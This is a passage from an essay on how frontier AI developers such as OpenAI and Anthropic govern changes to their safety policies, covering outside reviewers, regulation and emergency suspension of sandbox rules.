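OpenAI set itself conditions of this kind in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards "more protective". The public notice is useful, but OpenAI itself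 judges whether it has met the other conditions. If the last promise means staying more protective than the rival, it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The same procedure applies whether a change loosens or tightens the policy. However, if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report.

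Requiring approval by outsiders would go further. Suppose a company under pressure would wrongly loosen a needed rule 30% of the time, and an outside reviewer would wrongly agree 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly loosening the rule falls to 6%. It falls much less if the reviewer depends on the company for money or sees only the evidence the company selects. The assessors now working at OpenAI have access to its models and staff, but access alone doesn't give them a veto over changes to its rules.

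The developers themselves have proposed legal remedies. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing and regulators who can block releases, internal use and training. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan for shared limits on AI capability, under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. If shared limits bound every company, careful companies would no longer fall behind careless ones, which would remove much of the competitive reason for weakening a rule. However, a regulator could still weaken its rules under pressure from industry or from rivalry between countries.

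In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow. If rules could only be strengthened, though, outdated ones would accumulate, so there must also be a way to loosen them, sometimes quickly. For example, a ban on changing an approved sandbox might delay the repair of a newly discovered flaw. The head of security could be allowed to suspend the ban for 48 hours, provided that they tell the outside reviewer immediately and the ban resumes automatically afterwards. Permanently reconnecting the sandbox to the internet should require the reviewer's approval and evidence that the connection is safe with the strongest model the developer plans to test.
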